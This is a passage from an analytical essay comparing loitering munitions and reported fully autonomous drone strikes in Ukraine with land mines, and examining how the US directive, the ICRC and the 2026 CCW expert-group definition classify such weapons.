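The main objection to calling loitering munitions airborne mines is that manufacturers advertise most existing models as having a human in the loop, as Bode and Watts found. The weapon may suggest a target, but the operator must authorise the strike, can watch the flight over a two-way data link and can call off the attack. Bode and Watts conclude that such weapons do not fit neatly into the category of autonomous weapons, which distinguishes many of them from Harpy.

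Atherton's commentary does not separate the two groups clearly enough. It defines loitering munitions in general as autonomous missiles and cites Scharre's definition, under which no human can intervene. Yet it also includes the American Switchblade, which flies for about 15 minutes and offers video guidance. An operator who watches that video and chooses the person to hit is using something closer to a slow guided missile than to a mine.

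The finding also complicates Atherton's image of a bridge, because autonomy in loitering munitions has not simply increased with time. Harpy dates from the 1980s, but it is designed to need less human involvement after launch than most of its successors. Engineers could automate the search for radars early because radars were easy to recognise, while designers of later weapons for more varied targets mostly kept an operator.

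But the finding mostly concerns how companies describe their products, and those descriptions can change, as STM's did for the Kargu-2. Soldiers may also use a weapon in ways its maker did not intend. Bode and Watts say it is also unclear whether any army has fielded Harpy in an autonomous mode. They worry that an operator with a few seconds and little other information may approve whatever the machine suggests, much as Patriot crews did in Iraq.

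Keeping a human in the loop also requires a working radio link. Atherton noted in 2021 that requiring human approval would make these weapons less useful where an enemy jams communications, which is where armies would most want them. Both sides in Ukraine have since had strong reasons to remove the need for that link. Wahid Nawabi, the chief executive of Switchblade's maker, AeroVironment, has said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today".

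### Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported what may have been the first killings by fully autonomous drones. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told the magazine about a test two years earlier in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) identifies him as the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", Kokhanovskyy said. Ten drones struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants.

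If that is accurate, the drones used at Bakhmut resemble land mines more closely than Harpy does. AI identified the targets, but if the drones attacked everything they recognised within the area, the choice of area was the only human judgement about who would die. A civilian who walked into the field would have been in much the same position as one who walks into a minefield, though only while the drones were in flight.

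The evidence is thin, however. It comes from a maker of such drones, and people inferred the deaths afterwards with the help of piloted drones, according to *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026). Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in the technology. Small Wars Journal reports that he is now building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a human only at the last step. A company that wants to sell autonomy has a reason to emphasise it, whereas STM wanted to play down its weapon's autonomy after the Libya report.

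### Zaporizhzhia

Investigators have much more physical evidence about a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The first reports, including РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026), listed two dead and nine wounded. The death toll later rose to three: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The claim that the drone was autonomous comes from a New York Times investigation published in August, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises in detail.

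The newspaper relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniya drones, small winged aircraft that Russia uses for attacks. The drones had cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars each, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so the experts could see stored images of the terrain that could keep the drone on course, and code that they said showed which kinds of target it was trained to recognise.

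From this they inferred that an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that as it approaches, the software picks the final target, such as a propane tank, without further human input. Until then, according to Meduza, Russia and Ukraine had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to a target that an operator had already chosen, as a homing missile does.

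Earlier reports support part of this account. On 1 July, BlackSeaNews' *Дрони "Молнія" почали атакувати об’єкти без антени управління* (2026) described a Molniya without a control antenna that had hit a target in Ukraine. Two days later, Zakharchenko's *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) reported that Russia had begun deploying an autonomous version in large numbers. However, the officials and experts come from one side in the war, and the newspaper's photographs show two other drones, not the one that killed the three people. The missing antennas and radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering. The evidence for how the software chose its target depends more on the Ukrainian experts' reading of the code.

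Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is also true of someone who lays a mine, but the description omits the operators' decision about where to attack. According to the experts, they sent the drone to a petrol station in a city, where anyone would expect to find civilians. They knew far more about where it would strike than Harpy's user does.

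The drone that killed the three people was heading for the propane tanks when it crashed into a wall and exploded, according to Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. The software did not mistake the people for something else, so the crash is closer to the guidance failure Atherton described in 2021 than to the misidentification that worried Kallenborn. A pilot with a video link might have flown round the building, or might have hit the tanks and killed more people.

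## What the history does to legal definitions

In a 2021 article that Rešlová reprints, the journalist James Vincent provisionally defined killer robots as "machines that target combatants without human oversight". Harpy, which its manufacturer calls "an autonomous weapon for all weather", fits this definition, but Vincent pointed out that a land mine does too. Anyone drafting a rule on autonomous weapons therefore has to either accept that the definition covers mines or word it to exclude them.

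Elke Schwarz, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Vincent that the debate should move past "slippery and political" arguments about definitions and focus on what each weapon does. Drafters cannot follow that advice completely, because they have to specify what a rule covers, but the most successful rule on mines came close to following it.

### Three weapons under two definitions

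The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Whether a pressure mine meets that definition depends on what "select" means, but the answer has no practical effect because the directive lists mines among the weapons it does not cover.

Phalanx in automatic mode falls under the directive, since the definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive waives this for supervised weapons that protect crewed ships or bases from very fast or very numerous attacks, provided the targets are objects rather than people. Phalanx fits the waiver closely. An American equivalent of Harpy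 would need both approvals, because Harpy searches for targets far from anything it might be defending and nobody supervises it after launch.

These exceptions match weapons that US forces had owned for decades, and they do not depend on how a weapon selects its target. A mine and Harpy both react to whatever fits a profile, yet the directive does not cover mines and applies its strictest procedure to Harpy. This is reasonable for a department with separate policies on mines, but it is less useful for defining autonomy. A 2026 order to revise the directive could again change how it classifies weapons.

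The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons. Its August 2021 statement, which Rešlová also reprints, describes such weapons as ones that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention", and it treats a match with a target profile as selection. A pressure mine therefore qualifies by detecting weight, Phalanx by detecting speed and direction, and Harpy by detecting a radar signal, and the ICRC exempts none of them.

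The International Committee of the Red Cross sorts autonomous weapons by the rules it wants to apply to them. In 2021, it proposed banning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and banning those used against people. For the rest, it proposed human supervision and limits on targets, duration, area and scale.

The ICRC added that these proposals matched current practice, because armies mostly used autonomous weapons against military objects, for limited periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. That description fits Phalanx well but not mines, which can lie unsupervised in farmland for decades. The claim about current practice holds only if mines are excluded, so even an organisation with a deliberately wide definition of autonomous weapons sometimes reasons with a narrower one.

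### How states regulated mines

States have agreed on several sets of rules for mines without deciding what autonomy means. The first attempt at such rules followed the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, when navies first laid mines on a large scale. The mines sank neutral merchant ships as well as enemy warships, and some broke loose and drifted down the coast of China. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, the Chinese delegation said that mines had killed between 500 and 600 civilians, although China had been neutral. In *Mines*, the historian Richard Dunley calls these early devices the most basic form of autonomous weapon.

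Britain wanted a complete ban, but Germany and the United States opposed it. The resulting treaty, the Eighth Hague Convention, covers "automatic" contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. It forbids unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them, and it forbids anchored mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose. It also forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast for the sole purpose of stopping merchant ships, so a navy can easily excuse such mines by claiming a second purpose.

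Dunley judges the effort a failure. Germany used mines from the start of the First World War with little regard for neutrals. The British prime minister, Herbert Asquith, had called mines "a hellish device", but by October 1914 he had ordered their use "on a Napoleonic scale". Dunley argues that the effort failed because mines were cheap and effective, a state could plausibly deny laying them, and each navy expected its enemies to use them and so prepared to do the same.

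This is strong evidence that moral disapproval alone does not restrain a useful weapon. It is weaker evidence against the content of the 1907 rules, because a mine that disarms itself when it breaks loose would have spared many of the Chinese fishermen, whatever navies later chose to do. CCW negotiators have returned to the same idea. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's group of governmental experts (GGE) on LAWS, suggests timely deactivation and self-destruct mechanisms among its safeguards.

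The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 went further and banned a whole class of weapon. It defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The definition depends on who sets off the explosion. An explosive charge beside a path counts as an anti-personnel mine if it has a tripwire, but not if a soldier watching the path fires it by remote control. The ban does not cover mines designed for vehicles. The drafters did not have to take a position on whether a fuse selects, decides or understands anything.

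Five European states had left the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, by the end of February 2026. On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal because of the threat from Russia and Belarus, and Finland's government announced its own plan two weeks later. The United States never joined. The Biden administration limited American use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula in 2022, then agreed in 2024 to send them to Ukraine.

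The withdrawals fit Dunley's explanation, since Russia is not a party to the treaty and its neighbours expect to face its mines. Unlike the governments of 1914, though, these five gave notice and followed the treaty's procedure for leaving, which suggests they thought its definition was clear enough to bind them.

### What people argue from the history

Opponents of a ban can point to old weapons and warn that a prohibition wide enough to stop killer robots might also take away defences that navies have relied on for decades. A similar worry came up in Geneva on 31 August 2026, when the expert group debated its definition. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting, China feared that one sentence of the draft might cover ordinary missiles that people do control by intervening in their use. Brazil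 explained that the next sentence was meant to exclude "fire-and-forget" weapons, which have existed for a long time.

Few governments are proposing a treaty that would ban everything it defines, though the warning would be decisive against one. Pakistan's delegate told the meeting that the definition "does not by itself prohibit anything", and France and Chile made the same point. The prohibitions come later in the text and can be much narrower than the definition.

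The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows how narrow rules could work under a wide definition. It proposes banning autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Phalanx could still shoot down missiles and Harpy could still attack military radars, but anti-personnel mines would be illegal.

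Anti-vehicle mines would be harder to confine to targets that are military by nature, because a civilian bus can set off a pressure fuse just as an army lorry can. The ICRC worries about a civilian bus that carries troops for a while but is carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes it. The working paper does not discuss anti-vehicle mines, but a state that relies on them would have reason to oppose the restriction or ask for an exemption.

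The ICRC's proposed ban is worded almost like the Mine Ban Treaty and uses the history differently, as a precedent. If states could outlaw one weapon that people set off by being there, they can outlaw others. Beyond this precedent, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously risk unlawful attacks on civilians, or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups.

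Some scholars who favour regulation think the mine campaign is a poor model. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021) that autonomy is a function many weapons can have, whereas a mine is a particular kind of object. They also thought it risky to base the case for regulation on the claim that autonomous weapons cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, because better technology could undermine that claim. They preferred to stress human dignity and a general requirement of human control.

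Their objection about accuracy does not defeat the ICRC's proposal, which would ban a profile representing people however well the sensor recognised them. Their objection about objects is harder to answer. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse and watch soldiers destroy them, but a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not an operator is choosing its targets, and a software update could add the banned function. Dunley makes transparency a condition of successful arms control, and autonomous drones seem to meet that condition less well than mines do.

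Other governments draw the opposite lesson from the past. Russia and the United States argue that existing law makes a new treaty unnecessary, ThePrint reported in March 2026. The history of Phalanx gives this view some support, since navies have used it for decades without a special treaty. The history of land mines weakens it, because the general rules protecting civilians already applied when armies were laying Cambodia's minefields in the 1980s, and most states still concluded in 1997 that they needed a specific ban.

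### Atherton on limits

In a 2013 reply to Heyns, Atherton advised lawmakers to wait for the technology and adapt the law afterwards. In a 2021 Brookings commentary, Atherton instead treated regulation as urgent and considered two proposals from a report by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, without fully endorsing either.

One option was a full or partial moratorium, which Atherton thought would be difficult to achieve because so many countries already owned loitering munitions. Atherton also notes that radar-hunting drones let countries that cannot afford stealth aircraft destroy air defences, a capability that a moratorium would restrict. Atherton therefore saw limiting the weapons to their original job of attacking air-defence radars as a possible path. This is close to the ICRC's restriction to objects that are military by nature, although Atherton reached it by asking what governments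 might accept rather than what the law requires.

The other proposal was to have a soldier approve or refuse each target. Its military drawback is that the weapon would depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam. A limit on targets needs no such link. It would also do more than an approval rule to distinguish Harpy from a drone that hunts people.

In the same commentary, Atherton cites the Mine Ban Treaty and gives two reasons for it, that mines cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers and that they can persist for decades. Only the first reason applies strongly to a weapon that runs out of fuel within hours. The treaty is therefore strongest as a precedent for loitering munitions that target people, and quite weak for those that target radars.

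### The definition of September 2026

On 4 September 2026, the CCW's expert group adopted a description of lethal autonomous weapons by consensus, the closest states have come to a shared definition. Aurel Sari quotes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It covers a set of weapons and other components that together are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results and without an operator intervening.

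The reference to loss of life was new. The December 2025 draft had stated that a weapon could qualify even if someone used it only to damage objects or cause injury. Russia, the United States and India pressed to include lethality in the main definition, while Switzerland and France resisted.

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, limited the effect of the change by recording how the group understood the new wording. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, he said that "is capable of" applies to everything after it, including the manner of engagement, so what a weapon was designed for does not matter. On this reading, Phalanx meets the definition even when its crew approves every shot, because it has an automatic mode and could kill a helicopter's crew. Harpy meets it because people may be standing beside the radar it hits.

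A definition based on capability also avoids the problem that investigators faced in Libya. They could not establish which mode the Kargu-2 had been in, but under this definition they would need to know only that it had an autonomous mode. The drawback is that the definition would also cover a loitering munition whose operator always chooses the target, if its software could choose one without the operator.

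The status of mines is less clear. The main definition does not mention them, and the December draft left room for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". A government that wanted to exclude mines could argue that a pressure fuse engages a target but does not identify or select one. It could also rely on the group's mandate, which concerns "emerging technologies". China told the group that these should not include long-standing weapons that international law already regulates. Mines meet both conditions, since the CCW has a protocol on them. The argument is weaker for a newer design such as the Russian POM-3, which has a sensor that detects footsteps.

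Much of the August debate concerned a provision that excludes a weapon from the definition if the people carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets". The directive uses similar wording to classify homing missiles as only semi-autonomous. Pakistan objected that soldiers usually describe groups by their characteristics. If "tanks in this valley" counted as a specific group, a drone sent to find and destroy any tank there would fall outside the definition, and so would most of the weapons that had prompted the talks. The ICRC raised the same danger and suggested "group of specific targets" instead.

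In den Bosch answered that a specific group means one that the attackers have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. A weapon still falls under the definition if the attackers choose only a class of targets and leave the weapon to determine which members of it to hit. The same distinction separates a mine from a homing missile, and it groups Harpy with the mine.

Brazil saw a further gap, because someone might choose a specific target and then send a munition that searches for it for hours or even days while conditions on the ground change. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if the attackers also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement", and Switzerland supported the idea. Under Brazil's proposal, the definition would cover a weapon with Harpy's endurance even if its user had one particular radar in mind. In den Bosch's statement did not address the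 point.

Sari worries instead that the definition may cover too much equipment. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", but the adopted text requires only that they operate together. In a network, one sensor may detect a target, another may confirm it and a third device may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Sari warns that states might then have to treat equipment that is not itself a weapon as part of one and give it a legal review. The networked minefields under development in Poland and Estonia would raise this question, because a drone that operators send to check an alert could count as part of the mine.

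The draft the group took into its last session did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC considered this a serious weakness, and Sri Lanka and the Holy See asked for such a ban during the debate. But the ICRC still thought the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, and Human Rights Watch took the same view of the adopted text in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Turkey, however, joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations.

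### The review conference

Governments took up the expert group's report at the CCW's review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026. Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The CCW works by consensus, so either country could block it alone.

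Supporters of a mine ban met the same obstacle in the 1990s. The CCW's members agreed in 1996 to tighten its protocol on mines but not to ban anti-personnel mines, so a group of states that wanted a ban negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty outside the convention and finished it in 1997. The states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same. They would probably get stronger rules, including a ban on weapons that target people, but Russia and the United States would be unlikely to sign. Neither has joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and Russia's absence contributed to five of its neighbours leaving.
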